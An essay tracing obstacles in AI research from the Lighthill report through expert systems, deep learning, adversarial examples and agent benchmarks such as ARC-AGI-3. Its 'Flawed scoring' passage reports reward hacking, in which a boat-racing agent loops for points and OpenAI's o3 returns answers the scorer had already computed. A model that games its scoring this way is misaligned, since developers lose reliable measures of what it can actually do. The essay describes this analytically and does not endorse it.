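In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for his view of AI. His two-month survey, published with replies from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), named the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. In theorem proving, it had quickly cancelled the gains from faster computers. Programs that learned to recognise speech seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Lighthill found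 success only where programmers had supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge, as in DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics, or rules of thumb for cutting down a search, to deal with it. He expected that master-level chess would require programs to recognise patterns and solve simplified versions of a position, not just search better. He later lost a £250 bet he had made on better chess programs by 1978.

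He turned out to be wrong about what chess programs needed, which was mostly computing power. Belle reached master level in 1983 by searching faster on special hardware, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Speed helped less in Go, which has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so a computer a thousand times faster looks only 1.2 moves further ahead. Go programs also needed a way to learn, and they reached the top level in 2016, when AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned which moves were worth examining.

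### The perceptron and the first winter

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron solved a different problem by learning to sort simple patterns from examples, without anyone writing the rule. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a machine with 400 light sensors and about 1,000 artificial neurons. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes a 1958 newspaper report that the US Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk and be conscious.

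In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved how little a single layer of adjustable weights can do, and nobody at the time had a good way to train several layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which uses a calculation dating from 1970, could train hidden layers to represent useful features.

Funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing after 1969, and Lighthill's survey damaged confidence in British AI for almost a decade. Many histories call this period the first AI winter, but they disagree about its dates and severity. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that some sources date its start to around 1973, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The promise of practical applications had kept total AI funding up.

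The AI winters make it harder to judge an obstacle's difficulty by how long it lasted. For much of the time between 1969 and 1986, funders paid hardly anyone to work on multilayer networks.

### XCON and the price of knowledge

Lighthill had complained that programs worked only with detailed knowledge of one subject. The builders of expert systems made this their method and wrote such knowledge down as if-then rules. The best-known example was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers chose their own computer parts and often ordered ones that did not work together. The program corrected the orders and laid out the 90 or so components of a typical system.

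In R1, an average of about three other rules could follow any given rule, which allows about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 steps. But McDermott (1981) explained in *R1* that the rules captured enough about the components for the program to recognise what to do at each step, so it needed little search. By 1986, R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year.

Maintaining the knowledge then became the difficulty. Polit, a member of DEC's AI staff, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that the program had about 750 rules when it arrived in 1980. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, before they could maintain it themselves. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC later trained people for the job with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

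By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year (Soloway et al., 1987, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*). That is about 12 rules every working day. The program still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC designed a new rule language for its successor. Wright (1993) called this upkeep the most serious drawback to surface after DEC began using the program.

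Expert systems were also brittle, failing on cases their developers had not foreseen. Mitchell attributes this to common sense that experts use without noticing and so never put into the rules. Douglas Lenat gave the example of a medical program that might diagnose a rusty old car with measles. His answer was Cyc, a project whose staff had written 24.5 million rules by 2017 without coming near general intelligence.

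Some researchers expected trouble at the height of the boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 meeting at which Drew McDermott of Yale described an "AI Winter" in which every startup failed and funding vanished, though he thought it unlikely. His colleague Roger Schank admitted that he had not done what he had expected to do within ten years, and might not do it in fifty. He kept finding new reasons the problems were hard, while more and more people moved to commercial applications. An official from the US defence research agency had told him that the agency had more money than it could find researchers to fund.

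The market for expert systems crashed a few years later because, according to IEEE Spectrum, the systems needed specialised machines that could not compete with cheap desktop computers. That reason is commercial, so the second AI winter is only partly evidence of a technical limit.

Learning from data eventually removed much of the need to write knowledge by hand. Around 2020, language models began to learn from ordinary text a large share of the facts that Lenat's staff had been typing in. Brittleness has lasted longer, and the models that recommended walking to the car wash still showed it.

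### Many layers, but too little to learn from

Backpropagation made it possible to train more than one layer of a network, and some people thought no other method was needed. The linguist Mark Liberman recalls in Language Log's *All problems are not solved* that someone berated him in the mid-1980s for writing pronunciation rules by hand. Because a network with one hidden layer could in principle learn almost any function, the critic considered using other methods a kind of moral failure. The critic cited NETtalk, a network that learned to read aloud, but it did not perform very well.

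One difficulty lay in the training signal, the information about how each weight should change. Backpropagation carries it from the last layer to the first and multiplies it at each layer by the slope of the function that the units apply. The usual choice then was the sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 1/4. If the weights are around 1, the share of the signal left after k layers is at most

(1/4)^k

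Training a deep network sends an error signal backwards, multiplying it at each layer by the slope of that layer's units. A sigmoid unit's slope is at most one quarter, so over ten layers the slopes alone shrink the signal to less than one millionth of its size, and the earliest layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem, now called the vanishing gradient, in 1991. In 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design that eased it for networks that read sequences. Around 2010, researchers found better starting weights and began to favour a unit whose slope is exactly 1 whenever it is active. In 2015 a team at Microsoft added connections that let the signal skip layers, and trained a network 152 layers deep.

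Networks also needed more data and faster computers. IEEE Spectrum explains that the web supplied the data, while the video game industry had paid for the development of fast graphics chips. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's, used such chips to train AlexNet. It misclassified 15% of the images in the ImageNet competition, compared with 26% for the next best entry.

Hinton has since listed four problems with backpropagation in the 1980s. The data sets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose poor starting weights, and they used the wrong kind of unit. More resources fixed the first two problems, and better ideas fixed the last two.

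### Networks that see

Before AlexNet, engineers hand-designed the features that a vision program looked for. Deep networks learned the features themselves. Soon afterwards, in 2013, Christian Szegedy and his colleagues found that they could make such a network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples.

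Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues offered a simple explanation a year later. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the total. The total then rises by

ε × m × n

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that average 0.01 in size. Shifting every input by 0.01, in the direction that increases the sum, raises it by about 15. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the sum by only 0.04. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against someone who calculates the shifts.

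Training on attacked pictures helps, but it has not solved the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy on attacked pictures from a standard set. Undefended networks classify the original pictures almost perfectly. The researchers predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. People also scored about 90% on attacked pictures, because some attacks change what the picture shows.

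Deep networks also learn shortcuts, which Mitchell describes as statistical associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. In 2018 a team led by John Zech trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that a network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the hospitals, so an X-ray's source helped predict pneumonia in the training data but not in patients elsewhere.

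Mitchell uses the word "brittleness" for both these failures and those of expert systems. The causes differ, since XCON lacked necessary rules, while a vision network has learned unintended associations. But both work on familiar cases and fail unpredictably on others, so it is debatable whether deep learning revealed a new obstacle or ran into an old one.

### From language models to agents

Vision networks like AlexNet needed people to label each training picture. Language models learn from unlabelled text, and one model can handle many tasks that used to require separate programs. But language models also write fluent falsehoods, a weakness that had mattered little in programs that only sorted pictures. Kalai and colleagues trace these falsehoods partly to pre-training and partly to tests that reward guessing. Developers have reduced the problem but not removed it.

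The models also reasoned badly over several steps, but this improved quickly. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed a large Google model a few worked solutions before asking it school arithmetic problems. Its score rose from 18% to 57% without further training. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, soon reached gold-medal level in competition mathematics, though they still fail on some simple questions.

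Developers then began to use reasoning models as agents, which carry out long tasks through a harness. Agents have run into at least three difficulties.

**Flawed scoring.** Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, even if the developer didn't want it. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The program never finished the race but circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and scored 20% more than human players on average. A language model that can read and edit code has many more ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. Asked to make a program faster, for instance, it found and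 returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed.

**Long tasks.** Errors can build up over hundreds of steps, as LeCun's formula describes. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, but they are still less reliable on long tasks than on short ones.

**No lasting learning.** An agent that replaces an employee has to remember earlier work, which a system that answers single questions doesn't need to do. But training the agent on a new task may make it lose what it had learned, because the same weights store old and new skills and the update for the new task takes no account of errors on earlier ones. Psychologists described this "catastrophic forgetting" in 1989, and IEEE Spectrum still listed it as an unsolved problem in 2021. Developers often work around it by letting an agent keep written notes or by mixing old examples into the new training data.

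### Monkeys, trees and the Moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that people misunderstood this history from the start. He borrowed the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that every improvement in a program is progress along a single path to human-level AI. Mitchell relates that Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The monkey gets closer to the Moon, but it can't climb past the top of the tree. A reader of Language Log who took Dreyfus's class in the early 1970s remembers him joking about a researcher who puts one brick on another and notes that the pile has doubled in height.

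AI researchers gave Dreyfus a hostile reception. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of "generating curious arguments". Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 report half a century later and judged it largely correct about the methods of its time, for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by those methods. The difference matters because the methods of the 1960s did have built-in limits, and digital computers got past many of them by running neural networks instead.

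In 1961, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, doubted that the computers of the day were suited to recognising patterns. He suggested a design in which no single component has a simple, easily described function, which is a fair description of a deep network.

Mitchell lists four mistakes that make general AI look closer than it is. People assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, and that what is easy for them is easy for machines. They give programs and tests names that suggest human abilities, so a high score on a "reading comprehension" test looks like comprehension. They also assume that intelligence depends only on the brain, when bodies and emotions may be essential to it. She expected the cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment to continue, with common sense as the recurring obstacle.

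Mitchell's argument weakens confident pessimism too. If people are bad at judging which tasks are hard for machines, they may overestimate how hard the remaining tasks are. In 2021 she named conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots now converse fluently. She left open whether more layers and data could produce real understanding.

The first-step fallacy is to assume that a method's early success proves it will go all the way. Some first steps do lead there, though, or at least much further. Today's neural networks still learn by adjusting weights after errors, as the perceptron did, while little in them comes from XCON's rules. Yet someone comparing the perceptron with XCON in 1985 would probably have thought XCON more promising.

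### What ended each obstacle

The optimistic reading is that the list of obstacles is finite, because the human brain overcomes all of them. Researchers also overcame several of them with old ideas once computers were fast enough. In 1984 Marvin Minsky and Schank made a similar point about expert systems, but as a criticism. According to a *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, they thought the systems relied largely on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computing had made practical.

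The table dates each obstacle from when researchers had clearly described it or systems had clearly run into it. "Scale" means more data or computing power.

| Obstacle | Clear by | Largely overcome | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial explosion in chess and Go | 1956 | 2016 | 60 | Both |
| Only one trainable layer | 1969 | 1986 | 17 | New idea |
| Writing knowledge by hand | 1980 | 2020 | 40 | Both |
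| Too little data and computing power | 1986 | 2012 | 26 | Scale |
| Vanishing gradients | 1991 | 2015 | 24 | New ideas |
| Weak reasoning over several steps | 2020 | 2024 | 4 | Both |
| Brittleness, including shortcuts | 1980s | No | About 40 so far | |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1989 | No | 37 so far | |
| Adversarial examples | 2013 | No | 13 so far | |
| Exploiting flawed scoring | 2016 | No | 10 so far | |
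| Fluent false statements | 2020 | No | 6 so far | |
| Unreliability on long tasks | 2023 | No | 3 so far | |

Researchers have largely overcome six of the twelve limits, one through scale alone, two through new ideas, and three through both. Since five of the six required new ideas, there is little evidence here that scale alone will overcome the rest.

But many of those ideas were old. AlphaGo's designers combined tree search, reinforcement learning and convolutional networks, all of which existed by the 1980s. Reasoning models also depend on reinforcement learning, applied to language models that had only recently become good enough to benefit from it. These cases support the optimists' claim that more computing power can make a neglected idea work. However, researchers had to find the right combination, and some of the ideas were newer, such as the transformer, which dates only from 2017.

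The six obstacles that researchers overcame lasted between 4 and 60 years, with a median of 25. Four of the six open obstacles are at most 13 years old, so the fact that they remain unsolved doesn't suggest they are permanent. The other two, brittleness and catastrophic forgetting, have lasted over a decade longer than the median. They are the table's best support for the critics, both because they have lasted so long and because they are close to the critics' main complaints, that deep learning performs poorly on unfamiliar problems and can't keep learning.

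The table can't show whether obstacles are now being overcome faster, even though reasoning took only four years. An obstacle that appeared in 2020 could have been overcome by 2026 only if it took six years or less, and any slower ones from the same period are still on the open list. Faster progress would not be surprising, because research effort has grown enormously since the 1980s, but one quick success is too little evidence to measure it.

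The count also depends on judgement. Treating data and computing power as separate obstacles would credit scale with overcoming two of seven. Treating the explosion as overcome by Deep Blue instead of AlphaGo would cut its 60 years to 41 and give scale most of the credit. Hindsight also influences the choice of entries, which come from techniques that proved productive. McCarthy mentions others that researchers had tried and tentatively rejected by the 1970s, such as random search. The obstacles to those techniques may never have been named, let alone recorded as overcome.

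No table can include obstacles that nobody has met yet, and people can easily underestimate them. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reports, about three in five were too optimistic, expecting computers with adult human intelligence within 50 years, or by 2022. The other two in five thought it would take longer.

All three difficulties with agents had appeared earlier in simpler systems, as the boat race and the 1989 work on forgetting show. This is a mild sign that the list of obstacles may not be growing much, since repeatedly finding known obstacles suggests that few unknown ones remain. But that inference assumes researchers could have found any of the obstacles, and each AI technique has revealed only those that its systems were good enough to reach. For example, nobody could study how an agent's work holds up over six months while agents failed within the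 hour.

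## How limits named in the past have fared

The table lists eight failures that critics of deep learning, or psychologists studying neural networks, named before the outcome was known, with results up to November 2026. Such predictions are a harder test than obstacles listed with hindsight, which can be chosen to suit an argument. In the last column, "training" means a new way of training, and "tools" means anything a harness adds, including memory.

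| Limit | Named by | Mechanism blamed | Latest result | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense blunders | Marcus and Davis, 2020 | No model of the world | One model matches people on paired errand questions, but new trick questions still fool the best models | Scale and training |
| Novel abstract puzzles | Chollet, 2019 | Networks only fill in between their training examples | 98% on ARC-AGI-1, and 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Training and tools |
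| Long mathematical arguments | LeCun, 2023 | Errors multiply | 98% on a set of research-level problems | Training |
| Turning descriptions into software | Chollet, 2017 | Same as for puzzles | Success on at least half of benchmark tasks that take people 16 hours (May 2026) | Scale, training and tools |
| False statements | Marcus, 2022 | No trustworthy store of facts | Best score is 54 on a scale from −100 to 100 | Training and tools, in part |
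| Sample efficiency | Chollet, 2019; Pinker, 2022 | Learning by small adjustments needs many examples | Fewer moves than people in new games, after far more training | Training, in part |
| Continual learning | Psychologists, 1989 | New training overwrites old weights | Weights still stay fixed in ordinary use | Tools, as a workaround |
| Original concepts | Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | Text records results, not how people found them | People supplied most key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models | Little so far |

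Critics have been wrong most often about which tasks deep learning could not do, such as solving puzzles or writing software. They have been more accurate about how the systems learn.

### Frogs, fruit juice and proofs

Marcus and Davis collected errors as evidence that language models have no model of the world. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus gave GPT-2 a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 wrote that there were now seventeen. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died.

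Scott Alexander expected each larger GPT to avoid the blunders of the one before. Pinker doubted it in his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, though he allowed that it might happen. He also said Marcus and Davis would not be moving the goalposts if they kept finding new blunders, because he saw the examples as experiments on whether people use language the way GPT-3 does. That is reasonable for a question about psychology, but it matters whether the blunders are getting rarer when the question is whether engineering can overcome them.

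Limits named in the past are probably being overcome, but old examples can't show this, because once a blunder is famous, models can learn the answer from the discussion of it, as Danilevsky said of the car wash question. Results on new questions are mixed. The best model slightly outscored people on the paired questions by Li and colleagues, but the best model in the study by Wu and colleagues missed or ignored the hidden impossibility 45% of the time.

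Marcus also offered a bolder test in 2022. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a future "GPT-10" could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and say when to laugh. The model had to be a larger GPT-3 with nothing else added. No current model meets that condition, because developers have since changed how they train models as well as how large they make them. The pledge applies only to scaling without other changes, an approach hardly anyone still relies on.

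The critics have been most clearly wrong about mathematics. If errors multiply as LeCun's formula describes, long arguments should be among the first tasks at which language models fail. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on a corrected version of the set. Much of the improvement comes from reasoning models, which can correct their own mistakes.

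### What an ARC puzzle asks

Chollet's ARC puzzles are the best-documented case, because he explained in advance why he expected them to be hard for deep learning. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to slide the red object until it touches the blue one. The solver then gets a new grid and has to work out the size of the result and draw it with every cell correct.

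The puzzles use no language or facts about the world. They require only basic knowledge that Chollet considered close to innate in people, such as that objects persist, how to count to about ten and what "inside" means. He made every puzzle different and kept 200 of the original 1,000 secret.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the ARC puzzles. Each puzzle gave too few examples to learn from, and the test puzzles did not appear in the training set. To prevent anyone from getting a good score by using unlimited practice data, he chose puzzles he thought would be hard to generate automatically. He expected a solution to search for a short program that fitted the examples.

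He called his claims "highly speculative" and warned that they would fail if ARC turned out to have shortcuts. He had in mind the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell, who hoped in 1973 that progress in chess would carry over to thinking in general.

### From 20% to 98%

Program search won the first ARC competition in 2020 with a score of about 20%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the benchmark. Similar programs remained the best entries for three years. Language models grew much larger over the same period, but size alone hardly improved their scores, and the foundation reports that models without reasoning training still did poorly in March 2026.

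Progress had stalled until two changes within deep learning restarted it in 2024. One was test-time training, in which the network trains briefly on the puzzle's examples before it answers. Test-time training brought the winning score to 53.5%. (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists 55.5% for another team, MindsAI.) The other was the reasoning model. Both let the system adapt after it has seen the puzzle, which Chollet thought earlier networks could not do. He was right about the techniques of 2019 and about scale, but wrong if he meant that deep learning would never solve the puzzles.

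The foundation has replaced the benchmark twice. ARC-AGI-2 combines several rules in one puzzle and takes people about 300 seconds, up from about 30 for the first version. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Program search, competition winner | about 20% |
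| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Test-time training | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner, small network | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

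An ARC-AGI-3 score is not the share of games a model wins. For each level that the model completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h the number a typical successful human player took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. So a model could score about 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching people on some levels and failing the rest.

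### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because the harnesses let it remember different things. OpenAI had raised this issue in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

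Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses in September. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter, Astra still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Keeping earlier work evidently improved its score more than thinking longer about each move.

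The Standard results are also oddly uneven, at 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort. Perhaps a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its reasoning in its visible reply, which this harness preserves.

Which score to use depends on the comparison. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%. Many reports compare 99.9% with 7.8% instead, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage did so. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer in one respect, because the human players could remember their earlier thinking.

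ARC Prize concludes that Astra surpassed people on its measure of action efficiency. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. It calls the result a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation.

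The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and the foundation says it warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The run that scored 99.9% also cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

The number of actions also measures only what a player does inside the game. Under Chollet's 2019 definition, a fair comparison must include prior knowledge and earlier experience, and Astra's training gave it far more of both than any person has. The result is good evidence that a trained network can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but it isn't evidence against Pinker's complaint about how much material the network needed beforehand.

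### Whether a solved puzzle means a learned rule

Someone who understands a puzzle's rule should be able to do more with it than produce one answer. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five leading models five further tasks for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle: writing a program for the rule, judging whether new input-output pairs obeyed it, inventing a pair, repairing a faulty one, and working back from an output grid to a possible input.

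The three proprietary models drew the correct answer for 84–89% of the public puzzles. Each of the five models completed every further task for only 21–58% of the puzzles, and for 1–8% of 50 new ones.

Those last figures make the models look worse than they are. A model that managed each job 60% of the time, independently of the others, would manage all five only 8% of the time. The researchers did not test people on the five jobs, and they mostly ran the models with little reasoning effort. A more telling result is that models often contradicted a rule they had just written correctly as a program. Marcus made a similar complaint about the Tower of Hanoi, where models failed even after they had been given the procedure.

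A small network can also do well on the original ARC puzzles without being useful for anything else. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, that trained only on ARC data for a few hours on one chip. The company reports that the network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2. This counts against the idea that deep learning cannot handle such puzzles. It also supports Chollet's own worry that ARC might be solvable through shortcuts, because nobody would call this network generally intelligent.

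### Half the time and four times in five

The record for software is longer. METR times skilled people on programming tasks, runs models on the same tasks and estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January she had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, and by March she thought that was much too low.

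The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and for many of them it has had to guess how long a person would take. In May it listed Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything beyond that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

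An employer would want more than a 50% chance of success, and GPT-5's time horizon shrinks when a higher success rate is required. It was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures relayed on the forum LessWrong by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

These two figures also allow a rough check of LeCun's formula. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate and never repaired them, its chance of finishing a task of t minutes would be

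P(t) = 0.5^(t/137)

If GPT-5's error rate were constant, it would succeed 80% of the time on 44-minute tasks, but it measured 80% only on 25-minute tasks. It therefore failed more short tasks than predicted. Some tasks must be hard for the model for reasons other than their length.

AI agents do worse at everyday work than the benchmark results suggest. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks and forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Benchmark tasks have to be ones a program can mark, and real tasks are messier.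 He adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

Naam has good evidence that the benchmark overstates the present level, but weaker evidence about the trend. OpenAI warns that its staff may hand over different tasks as the models improve. If the new tasks are harder, the success rate will understate the progress. The rate also ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users, so no single time horizon can describe both kinds of work.

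### What agents still get wrong

False statements remain common enough for companies to compete on avoiding them. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model leads a new test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience v1.1, with 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. The first version of the test subtracted the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counted a refusal as zero. If the new version works the same way, a model could score 54 by answering 77% of questions correctly and 23% incorrectly. A model that made no false statements could get the same score by answering 54% correctly and declining the rest. The score would therefore combine missing knowledge with false statements, and critics complain only about the false statements.

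In 2022, Marcus asked for a long-term memory that stores and retrieves facts reliably. He also quoted Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who thought a paradigm shift was nearly certain because GPT-3 had no external memory. Harnesses, the software built around a model, now provide one, and Astra's ARC scores show how much difference that can make. But the model's weights don't change, so a model that loses its stored notes has to learn a game again.

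Research judgement is another weak point. iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one doubted this would last. OpenAI's post-training and safety specialists said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models helped carry them out. Some pre-training specialists had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. The researchers may overrate their own contribution. If Codex's ideas were really new, they would be slight evidence against Benson-Tilsen's prediction.

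### Who gets the credit

Marcus counts tools and code execution as the symbolic parts he has been asking for since the 1990s, while others count them as deep learning's own progress. Both sides can cite Astra, a trained network that wrote symbol-manipulating programs for a maze game with guards. Using PRO-LONG, an outside group's harness that lets it run code, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against the game.

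Marcus anticipated this dispute in 2022, when he complained that Alexander's phrase "deep learning based model" was too vague to bet on because it could cover a hybrid in which deep learning was one mechanism among a dozen. He imagined a first AGI that was half language model and half something like Cyc, with both camps claiming victory. To count as a paradigm shift, he said, a change would have to make the language model one component of a larger system, such as one with a memory where the model could write and read symbolic propositions.

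Astra's notes come close to that, even without code. During one game it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. P works as a variable, and the notes are a memory that the model writes and reads. Going by the 2022 wording, Marcus can reasonably claim that the shift has happened. But Astra came up with this notation after training, and nobody designed it or built it into the system. People who trust in learning would expect symbols to appear this way.

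One way to distinguish the two accounts is to run the same weights on new problems with and without code execution, changing nothing else. If performance collapses without code, the separate symbolic machinery is essential. Only the developers can run this test with confidence because, as *ARC-AGI-3* points out, a company's model may use tools that outsiders can't see.

It would also help to keep the tools the same and change the network. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained its designers' ideas about how to play, so they deserve much of the credit for the 97.1%. If a stronger network did well on every unseen game with only a plain code interpreter, more of that success would be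 due to the network.

Marcus originally made a narrower claim, that networks trained in the ordinary way lack operations over variables. Researchers could test this by asking a model to apply a simple rule to unfamiliar symbols, in strings longer than any it trained on, without writing out steps or running code. Reliable success would suggest that the network had learned the operation. If the model succeeded only when it could write out its steps, that would suggest it needs an outside memory to hold the variables.

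Human writing is full of algebra and computer code, so Astra may have picked up its shorthand from people. A more expensive test would be to train a network on text without any formal notation and see whether it invents one. If it did, Marcus would find the result hard to explain, but if it never did, he could say that deep learning had borrowed the symbols rather than discovered them.

Tools added to a network can also later become part of it, so an addition that supports Marcus one year may be part of an ordinary deep network the next. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, led to reasoning models, and the foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses to be built into models in the same way.

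### How each side picks its evidence

Critics usually publish the prompts that a model fails on, but not how many they tried, so readers can't tell a model that fails often from one that rarely does. Wu and colleagues did count failures, but only on questions that a strong model had already got wrong.

Developers have the opposite bias. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 software because it was puzzled by Sol's low score. It says a low score on another public benchmark had surprised it before, and that it traced that score to a similar cause. Both corrections may be right. But a company has much less reason to look for faults in a test its model passes, so errors that raise scores are likely to go uncorrected for longer.

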